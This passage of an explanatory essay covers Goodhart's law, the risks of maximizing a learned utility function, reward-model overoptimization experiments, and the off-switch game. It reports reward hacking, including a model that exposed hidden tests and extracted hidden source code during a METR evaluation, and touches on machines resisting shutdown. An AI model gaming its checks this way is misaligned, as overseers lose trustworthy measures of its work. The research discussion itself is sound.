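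For a narrow task with a few unknown quantities, a mostly correct model of a person's mistakes will often be good enough, and experiments can check whether it is. Such experiments are much weaker evidence that the model would be good enough for inferring a complete utility function. The observer in Hong and colleagues' experiments had to infer only one number, and the robot in Freedman and colleagues' had to infer only two weights. Typical-case results also apply only if the learned utility function is used in situations like those where it was tested. A system that searches for the highest-scoring outcome may instead bring about the situations where the error is largest.

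## Why maximization selects outcomes the learned utility gets wrong

The posts in *Value Learning* argue at length that an observer will infer the wrong utility function from behavior. They give much less space to the premise that maximizing a slightly wrong function can be catastrophic, which they mostly take from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

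We can't tell from either version how much is lost. People often act on slightly wrong ideas of what is good for them, and the results are usually tolerable. Whether a powerful maximizer would do much worse depends on where its utility function is wrong and by how much.

### The best of many options

Suppose a system scores options with a learned utility function, and each score is the option's true utility plus an error. True utilities and errors are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option that scores 4 then has a true utility of 2 on average, because half of the variance in scores comes from the errors. This is lower than its score but still far better than a typical option, and searching harder finds better ones.

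Suppose that one option in a million is also overrated by 1,000 points, for reasons unrelated to its true utility. A search that finds such an option will choose it, though its true utility is 0 on average.

| Options searched | Average worth of the top scorer, normal errors only | Chance that the search includes an overrated option | Average worth of the top scorer, with overrated options |
|---|---|---|---|
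| 100 | 1.8 | 0.01% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.7 | 99.995% | 0.0 |

With the same learned utility function, the weak search does as well as before, but the strongest search ends up with an option no better than a random pick. The designer would probably not notice the problem in advance, because the overrated options add only about 0.001 points to the average size of the error. A random sample would need about three million options to have a 95 percent chance of including one. A utility function can therefore be very accurate on average and still lead to high regret when a powerful system maximizes it.

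In this example the extra searching is wasted but does no harm. Searching also does no harm on average whenever the errors are independent of the true utilities, because raising an option's true utility then can't lower its chance of scoring above a given threshold. The options above the threshold are therefore on average at least as good as options in general. That is enough when a random option would be acceptable, as with holidays in a brochure, but not for a system that could rearrange everything on Earth, because almost none of the possible arrangements would keep anyone alive.

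If the errors depend on true utility, searching more options can lead to a worse choice. Suppose every overrated option is worth −1,000 points but is overrated by 2,000, so it outscores all the ordinary ones. On average, the top scorer among 100 options is worth 1.7, but the top scorer among 10,000 is worth about −7.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

When the errors are normally distributed, the system chooses options partly for their errors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this regressional Goodhart and describes it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), it seems to be the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because a system that knows how its errors are distributed can use Bayes' rule to discount its scores. If all errors have the same variance, the discount halves every score and leaves the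 ranking unchanged, but the ranking can change if some scores are more reliable than others. For example, an option that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 is worth 2.4 on average, while the option that scored 4 is worth only 2.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other kinds:

- In extremal Goodhart, selection leads into situations where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds.
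- In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher changes her pupils' test scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both longer and better. A system that learned to value length would write longer answers without making them better.
- In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. The usual illustration is a story about colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

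A system that maximizes a learned utility function might run into all four kinds. The extremal kind is most relevant to ambitious value learning, which is supposed to work in situations no human has faced.

### Leaving the situations the data covered

Suppose a dinner with x guests is worth 10x − x² points to a man. He likes company but crowds tire him, so five guests are ideal, at 25 points. He has never invited more than three. The observer has records of evenings with 0, 1, 2 and 3 guests, and we can assume for now that it knows what they were worth to him: 0, 9, 16 and 21 points. It fits the line 7x + 1 to these values, which is off by only 1 point on every recorded evening. If the house holds twenty guests, a system that maximizes the line will invite twenty, because the line predicts 141 points, but the dinner will actually be worth −200 points to the man.

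Maximizing the score led the system to pick the evening on which the line is most wrong. The highest score within the recorded range is 22, so any option that beats it has to lie outside that range. A system that is supposed to find better outcomes than people have found will keep choosing options outside the data, and the further out it can go, the less evidence the data provide for its scores.

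Manheim and Garrabrant call this case model insufficiency. The terms that a simple model leaves out are small in the observed region and grow outside it. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which even a correctly learned relationship stops holding beyond some boundary. Wind speed, for example, varies with height differently above and below the top of the atmospheric boundary layer. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the system's behavior may change sharply with little or no warning.

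Shah's assumption of unlimited data removes part of this problem, and *What is ambitious value learning?* sets distributional shift aside for that reason. The observer could place the man in a simulated dining room with twenty guests and see that the line is wrong. Even if the observer still fitted a straight line, it would do less damage. The best line through the values for 0 to 20 guests slopes downward, so the system would have the man dine alone, leaving him 25 points short of his ideal evening instead of 225.

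But the observer doesn't know what the evenings are worth to him. It sees only what he does, and at a party of twenty he may smile, thank everyone for coming and beg them to stay. An observer whose mistake model doesn't account for politeness will conclude that he is enjoying himself, and simulating more parties will only reinforce that conclusion. A system that maximizes the resulting function will favor situations in which people's behavior most overstates their enjoyment.

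### Utility functions that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a robot whose utility function omits some of the things a person cares about. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the person's utility increases with each of them. The robot's function also increases with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L. A resource constraint limits which states are possible:

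C(s) ≤ 0,

where C increases with every attribute. Once the resources are used up, having more of one attribute means having less of another. The robot is assumed to push its own function as high as the constraint allows.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its utility function is at its minimum there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the function includes.

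This need not be a disaster. In the paper's example, a website has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best arrangement gives each attribute 5 points, for a total of 20. If the designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective, it gives those two about 7.1 points each and the others 0. The total is then 14.1, which is 29 percent less than the best arrangement provides.

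The second theorem gives two conditions for unlimited losses. First, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach at least this level must be bounded. Roughly speaking, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, then for any given level of utility, the robot ends up below that level if the attribute's minimum is low enough.

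Two goods with a shared budget, x + y ≤ 10, show what the conditions do. The robot's function includes only x. If the person's utility is x + y, the first condition fails, because the robot can trade y for x forever and the total stays at 10. Suppose instead that each good matters less the more of it there is:

U = 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y).

An even split is worth 1.99. If y can't fall below 0, the robot ends at x = 10 and y = 0, which is worth 1.00. If y can fall to −5, it ends at x = 15 and y = −5, which is worth about −146.

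For the loss to keep growing, the omitted attribute has to be something that can get very bad and whose decline keeps freeing resources. On the website, pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead, which is why the loss stopped at 29 percent. Sleep, clean air and political freedom seem closer to attributes whose decline frees resources, since whoever gives them up can usually get something else in return, at least for a time.

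The theorem also assumes that the robot's function never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, the robot does improve outcomes if people keep revising its function as the world changes. It also improves them if it can hold the omitted attributes constant.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Omission is one source of error, but other researchers study only the size and frequency of errors, whatever their cause. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed quantity, because a few days account for a large share of the gains and losses.

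Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a system that accepts only options whose score V + X is above a bar, where V is true utility, with a finite average, and X is an independent error. They prove that the result depends on the tails of V and X. If V has no upper limit and the tail of X falls faster than any exponential, the average true utility of the accepted options grows without limit as the bar rises. If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than usual) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, that average eventually falls back to the average for all options. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although it means only that the optimization did not raise average true utility.

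How well a high score indicates high utility depends on the tails of the error distribution. An option that scores 20 might have a true utility of 10 and an error of 10, or a true utility of 0 and an error of 20. If both quantities are normal with standard deviation 1, the first combination is about e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, so a high score is good evidence of high utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a single enormous error is much more likely than high utility and a large error together, so a very high score is mostly evidence of a large error.

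El-Mhamdi and Hoang also assume independence and work out several combinations. A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution whose density falls as a fixed power of size.

| True utility | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Average utility keeps rising, though the scores of the top options become less and less informative |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Average utility rises, then levels off |
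| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Average utility rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Between 0 and 1 | Log-normal | In a numerical calculation, average utility rises, falls and rises again |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes a nearly perfect guide to utility |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Among the top options, higher scores eventually go with lower utility |

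In the exponential case, utility can stop rising at quite a good level. If the average error is 0.1, the selected options are worth 0.90 on average out of a possible 1.

When a score's errors follow a power law, maximizing it can be dangerous even if it looks reliable. As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that if the correlation between score and utility is 0.9, selecting a smaller fraction than the top 49 percent may already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14 percent. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would take a correlation of 0.99995, and a superintelligent planner would select a far smaller fraction than that.

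Kwa and colleagues mainly study a safeguard that developers use when they train chatbots on human feedback. The developers reward the model according to a learned reward function but subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. If rewards are heavy-tailed under the original model, this penalty can fail. For example, a policy could behave like the original model except that, with a small probability c/t, it gives an answer with a reward above t. This raises its average reward by roughly c or more. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero, so the policy can earn a large extra reward from very rare, greatly overrated answers with almost no penalty. Many other policies also earn high rewards, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find this one.

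Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models and found that the rewards looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. If the errors were also independent of true utility, harder optimization should have kept increasing true utility. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that true utility declines after a point, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true utility.

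### Errors that depend on true utility

An example in a footnote to Kwa and colleagues' paper shows how much depends on assuming that error is independent of true utility. True utility is normal with standard deviation 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other options have no error. The scores are right on average at every level of utility, and none of the errors are heavy-tailed. But mediocre options with large positive errors exceed a high threshold far more often than excellent options do, so strict selection accepts almost only mediocre ones. The paper says that their average utility approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, which is still mediocre, because the better mediocre options exceed the threshold more easily than the worse ones.

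In the same example, strict selection becomes harmful if the errors affect only the options worth between −3 and −2. Mild selection still helps, but under very strict selection the average utility of the selected options approaches −2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which this average falls toward minus infinity as selection becomes stricter. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of utility, but its tail gets heavier as utility gets worse.

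These examples are artificial, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggests how such a dependence could arise. When a utility function leaves out something that competes for resources, sacrificing it can raise an option's score while lowering its true utility, so large errors and bad outcomes occur together near the top of the ranking. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment without the independence assumption.

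El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a dependence that comes from a wrong model of a person. A recommender system suggests items to a user whose taste drifts toward whatever the system has shown. The designers know the user's original taste but underestimate the drift. They compare 100,000 candidate algorithms by estimated satisfaction, which correlates at 0.8 with actual satisfaction. The algorithm with the highest estimate, 61,099 points, produces only 986 points of actual satisfaction, while the best candidate produces 56,539.

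This result depends heavily on the formula for satisfaction, under which an item that misses the user's taste by 0.01 gives less than a tenth of the satisfaction of a perfect match. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as suggestive, not as compelling evidence. Still, it shows that one wrong assumption about a person can produce a score that tracks satisfaction well on average but fails for the option the designers would choose.

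### Mistaking a means for an end

An observer of people's choices can easily conclude that they want something for its own sake when they want it as a means to something else. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a theorem from his work with Marklund and Infanger about how much damage a small mistake of this kind can do.

Their example has three states, which we can picture as days in the life of a man who loves concerts. An ordinary day is worth 0 points to him. After each ordinary day, he has a 1 percent chance of being able to queue for tickets the next day. He loses 1 point if he queues, gains 100 at the concert the day after, and then returns to ordinary life. If he goes to every concert he can, he gains 99 points every 102 days on average, or 0.97 points a day.

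An observer sees how eagerly he joins the queue and concludes that queueing itself is worth 5 points to him. Under this learned reward, going to concerts earns 1.03 points a day, but staying in the queue earns 5. A system that maximizes the learned reward will keep him in the queue forever. Under his actual reward, he will lose 1 point every day, the worst possible average.

The theorem concerns learned rewards that mix true reward with long-term value, which is how much better off someone is for being in a given state, counting everything that follows. For the man, standing in the queue has a value of about 97 points relative to an ordinary day, because a concert is coming. However small the share of value in the mixture, the best policy under the learned reward will be the worst one under the true reward if the concert's reward is large enough and the chance of tickets is small enough.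 With the numbers above, a share of just over 2 percent is enough.

The error is arguably not slight. Five points is little compared with a concert, but it is five times what the man can earn on an average day, and the system maximizes the average. The theorem is still worrying because the mistake is a natural one. People's choices depend on what they expect to happen later, and common methods of reward learning don't separate this from what they enjoy now. Van Roy cites a 2017 experiment in which people compared short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. A system trained on their choices climbed the ladder and stalled at the top.

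### When close enough is good enough

An approximately right utility function might lead to an approximately good world. Shah himself accepted this possibility in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*. A reader had suggested first learning how people want their lives to go, then inferring their utility function only from lives that go that way. Shah replied that this assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want their lives to go, and the reader agreed that they almost certainly are. Shah wrote that the system would then not infer the true utility function, but might infer one "sufficiently close that we get a great future". He later added that missing the target might lead to something "only very slightly suboptimal".

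This is consistent with the premise he later restated, which is only that a slightly wrong utility function *can* lead to catastrophe. But an argument against ambitious value learning has to show more than that catastrophe is possible, and the optimistic view is provably right under some conditions.

The simplest guarantee comes from limiting the largest error. If the learned utility of every option is within δ of its true utility, the system loses at most 2δ compared with the best possible choice, because it can underrate the best option by at most δ and overrate the option it picks by at most δ. This bound holds however many options there are and however hard the system searches, but the limit on error must hold for *every* option. Training and testing measure the average error in observed situations, and the table of overrated options shows that the average is a poor guide to the largest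 error.

Small errors in weighting are also fairly harmless when the trade-offs are smooth. Suppose the website's learned utility function includes all four attributes but gives two of them 20 percent too much weight and the other two 20 percent too little. The system still achieves a total value of 19.6 out of 20. The loss is only 2 percent because, near the best arrangement, shifting a little from one attribute to another hardly changes the total.

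The argument for ambitious value learning assumes that human values are fragile, but whether it is right matters less here than one might expect. If each of the four attributes were indispensable, the value of the site would be their product instead of their sum. The same misjudged weights would then still preserve 85 percent of the best value, while leaving out two attributes would preserve none of it.

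For a system that can get close to the best arrangement, it therefore matters a great deal whether the observer has misjudged the weight of something or missed it. The inference errors in the earlier sections are often omissions or worse. The observer who thinks that a procrastinator doesn't care about her paper has in effect dropped it from her utility function. The robot that infers a liking for lava has the sign wrong, which is worse than an omission because a maximizer will then pursue what the person wants to avoid. The observer who values tea as highly as a seat belt has included both, but the weights are so far from the true ones that the reassuring calculation for 20 percent doesn't apply.

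Even severe errors in a learned utility function could escape testing if only a powerful search would find them. A defender of value learning could answer that the worst errors would be the easiest to notice, but that seems right only for errors that show up in ordinary situations. Another response is to make the system search less hard, which is the idea behind quantilizers.

True utility may instead have a heavier tail than the error. If the best futures are enormously better than ordinary ones, and the errors are smaller and independent of true utility, then very high scores would be excellent evidence of very good outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem supports this, but they suspect that in practice it may matter more whether the worst outcomes are more extreme than the best. If they are, and a system's measure mostly misses how bad they are, selecting strictly for high scores could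 favor them. They call this discussion speculative because the goal and the error would probably not be independent.

Every result in this area assumes something about the errors, but nobody has measured the errors that a utility function learned from human behavior makes on the outcomes a superintelligent system could bring about. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) makes the related point that papers such as Manheim and Garrabrant's and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's investigate Goodhart's law but don't address which models would be informative about whether it could lead to human extinction.

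## Experiments on optimizing learned rewards too hard

Researchers have tested on a small scale what happens when a system maximizes a learned reward. They fit a reward to judgments about a video game or a chatbot's answers, optimize it, and separately measure whether they are getting what they wanted. Often this separate measure rises until overoptimization begins, then falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

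### Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the tasks' own rewards. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to assign rewards that predicted their choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximize those rewards. The mistake model was Boltzmann rationality plus a 10 percent chance that the contractor answers at random, however different the clips are. In other runs, a program replaced the contractors and always chose the clip that earned more of the task's own reward. That reward was also used to measure how well the agents actually performed.

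Christiano and colleagues trained the agent and the reward model together, drawing new comparisons from the agent's latest play. They report that this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. They also tried training the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. According to Vitalab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024), a summary of the paper, agents then performed poorly because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part led to bizarre behavior. Such a reward model misled the agent in Pong, among other games. The cause is similar to that of the dinner for twenty, because a reward model that has seen only a beginner's play has to extrapolate once the agent improves.

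Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added recordings of human play to the comparisons and tested the method on nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Most of the comparisons again came from a program with access to the game score. The team also trained agents on frozen reward models, which received no further comparisons, and reported several cases of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high learned reward without doing the task well. Even when the reward model was updated regularly, agents that learned from comparisons in Private Eye did much worse than agents that only imitated the recordings and used no learned reward, unless the recordings also supplied some of the comparisons.

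### The gold reward model

Chatbot answers don't come with a score as video games do, so measuring their true quality throughout optimization would take a great many human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The researchers used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized the smaller models' scores and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

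They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest learned reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized system and the original language model. For each method, the gold score, measured relative to the original model's, followed a formula in d with positive constants α and β fitted to the data. The formulas also give the points where the gold score turns.

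| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Turning point | d = α / 2β | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Whole gain lost | At twice that distance | At about 2.7 times that distance |

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly with n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at the best of about 150 answers and fall back to the original model's level at the best of about 24 million. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model, and at a given KL divergence it has produced less of the initial gain in gold score and less of the later loss. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal learned reward instead, the results were more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

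The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. Weak evidence also suggested that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size. If that holds generally, testing on held-out comparisons is more informative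 about overoptimization than the example of the rare overrated options suggests.

Two other results were less expected. A language model of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. When the researchers penalized the system for moving away from the original model, the gold score at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much as stopping it early would. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the settings they used.

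### How general the curve is

Some developers skip the reward model and train a chatbot directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization there too, using the language model GPT-4 to judge which answers were better. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's judgments with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence, but a curve quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length was not the whole explanation.

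Optimizing a flawed reward does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. For example, adding a constant to every reward changes no choices and so does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point and cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who identified conditions under which the true reward rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The paper also describes a system in which only the prompt was changed. One change raised a score called rationale alignment from 23 to 80 percent by mimicking the expected wording, but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

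Optimizing a learned reward sometimes does damage early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model for 476 steps by reinforcement learning on an imperfect measure of answer quality. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and much more legal jargon. A score for how authoritative they looked had risen from 0.84 to 0.98.

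### More comparisons

Since larger reward models and more data both delay the turning point, a developer might hope to push it out of reach. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A developer who has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K can then gain roughly

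σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

over the original model at best, where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Allowing K to grow beyond log(pM) brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

This bound rises extremely slowly with M. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log(pM). Even if every answer were relevant to every question, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would require a trillion comparisons.

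The independence assumption is strong because it implies that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalize from the answers they were trained on, so the experiments are the more important part of the paper. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models that learned from it had 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions.

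For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80 percent for √M, and 57 percent for a straight line. The data rule out faster growth but hardly distinguish the first two curves. For the two larger reward models, statistical tests favored √log M when the gold model's labels were free of noise. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fits weakened somewhat, to around 95 or 96 percent, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest model. The slow growth also appeared when they reweighted the sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning, but they did not run actual reinforcement learning.

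### Retraining the reward model

Christiano and colleagues had already found that fresh comparisons help an agent in a video game. For chatbots, Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much the same approach would help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score is

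d(α − β log d + β log k).

The peak is then k times as high and k times as far from the original model as before, so every round moves the turning point farther out but never removes it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. The chatbot had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion stood in for people. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. But the gains shrank with each round and had mostly leveled off after three. Every variant tried still showed some overoptimization after four rounds.

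This falls short of the predicted peak, which would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but it isn't a clean test. Gao and colleagues imagined a chatbot that carries on from where the last round stopped. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the most reliable procedure was to keep all the comparisons from earlier rounds but reset the chatbot to its original state each time. Chatbots that carried on from the previous round had already overoptimized, and new reward models largely failed to repair them.

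Wolf and colleagues also tested ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models in the hope that when one model overrates an answer, the others will not. With small reward models, averaging the models from all the rounds so far was no better than using the latest one alone. With larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did much better, and came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical justification for ensembles. But ensembles can only catch errors on which their members disagree, and reward models that learned from the same judges may well overrate the same answers. An earlier paper by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking."

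The most encouraging results come from more capable models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each text and then gave it a score, which served as the true measure. The model being trained also supplied a grader that took little compute to run, and reinforcement learning maximized that grader's scores.

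Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans, but it took on the order of 100,000 expert grades. When training used a cheap grader that was never updated, the expert's scores began to fall within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton then updated the grader between rounds, either by rewriting its instructions or by fine-tuning it on the expert's critiques of the latest texts. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved.

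| Cheap grader | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with training stopped when the expert's scores fell | 8% | 39% |
| New written grading guidelines each round | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Fine-tuned each round on the expert's full critiques | 80–100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning needed 3 to 20 times fewer expert grades than direct training for the stories, and 10 times fewer for the plans. Training against a grader that had learned only from the expert's numerical scores, without the critiques, led to overoptimization within 200 steps in every round, even though that grader had as much data as the best version. One plausible explanation is that a critique includes the reasons a story is good, while a grader trained only on scores has to infer them from whatever features go with high scores.

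So fresh feedback can keep the system from reaching the turning point throughout a training run. The evidence is limited to two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. The 100 percent also refers only to what training on the expert's scores achieved before Ye and Benton stopped it early. They stopped it because the outputs were starting to become alike, which suggests that the expert's scores were themselves an imperfect measure of good stories.

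### Rewards checked by programs

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward with a program that compares the model's answer with the correct one or runs the model's code through a set of tests. There is then no reward model to overrate a wrong answer, but the program checks only what its author thought of, and code can pass every test without doing what the task required.

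METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited such gaps more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The evaluation was meant to estimate the length of tasks the model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. In one, the model submitted intermediate solutions containing code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted these attempts as failures, over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it left them out. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement.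 The results don't show where a turning point lies, because the graders were programs for checking software tasks, not learned accounts of human values, and METR was evaluating the model, not training it. They do show a system actively working around its score, which Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once systems could.

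### From chatbot rewards to a complete utility function

These learned rewards all score something narrow, such as an answer, a story or a few seconds of a game, and the reward models were trained on at most a few hundred thousand judgments. A defender of ambitious value learning could point out that Shah's version assumes unlimited data, and that the turning point comes later in every experiment that adds data. The reward models were also small, so the results may be a poor guide to how a far more capable system would generalize from what it knows about people.

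But the experiments with gold models leave out systematic labeling mistakes, which extra data can't fix. The gold model's labels either match the true measure or differ from it only by the random noise that the reward model's training assumes. The observer's mistake model is therefore essentially right, and the remaining errors come from having too few comparisons or too small a network. Human judges do make systematic mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More feedback from the same camera angle would only have confirmed the judges' impression. Gao and colleagues call the gap between people's labels and what people really want the main limitation of their work, and cite Armstrong and Mindermann on it.

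The size of the losses also depends on the setting. When a chatbot is overoptimized, its answers get worse, perhaps worse than before training, but a bad answer is about the worst it can produce. The experiments confirm that ordinary optimizers find and favor options that a learned reward overrates. They can't show how bad those options would be if the system had far more power over the world, because that depends on what the system can do.

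Gao and colleagues left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model in most of their experiments, and Wolf and colleagues used a very small one, so their curves show what happens with little restraint on optimization. A chatbot can stay close to its original model and still be useful, because that model already writes reasonable answers. Ambitious value learning has no comparable starting point, since it is meant to go far beyond what people already do.

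To stop optimizing when quality peaks, someone has to be able to tell that it has peaked. When Ye and Benton revised their grader's instructions, they collected about 100 expert grades after every 50 steps to check whether quality had begun to fall, because they found the damage hard to reverse. Nobody could supply such grades for a plan that covers the whole future before the system acted, and the learned utility couldn't be used to detect the peak because it would keep rising both before and after it.

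## Utility uncertainty and limited optimization as repairs

Some researchers have tried to build restraint into the optimizer itself rather than rely on someone to stop it in time. If a system is unsure what people want, it has a reason to check with them before it acts. Settling for a fairly good action also makes a system less likely to pick one that its utility function badly overrates. Both repairs keep a learned utility function, and each answers only part of the case against maximizing one.

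### Why an uncertain machine defers

An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a person and a machine that share a reward function only the person knows. The machine starts with a prior over possible reward functions and learns more from what the person does. It acts while still learning, so it can also ask or wait. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this approach as one of three ways to stop a machine from resisting shutdown. The others make the machine indifferent to shutdown or have it plan as if shutdown could never happen.

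Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. Stuart Russell was one of the authors. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once and disable its off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. A rational person allows the plan only if U is positive. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting therefore gains the robot

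Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}.

Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse. If the robot is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

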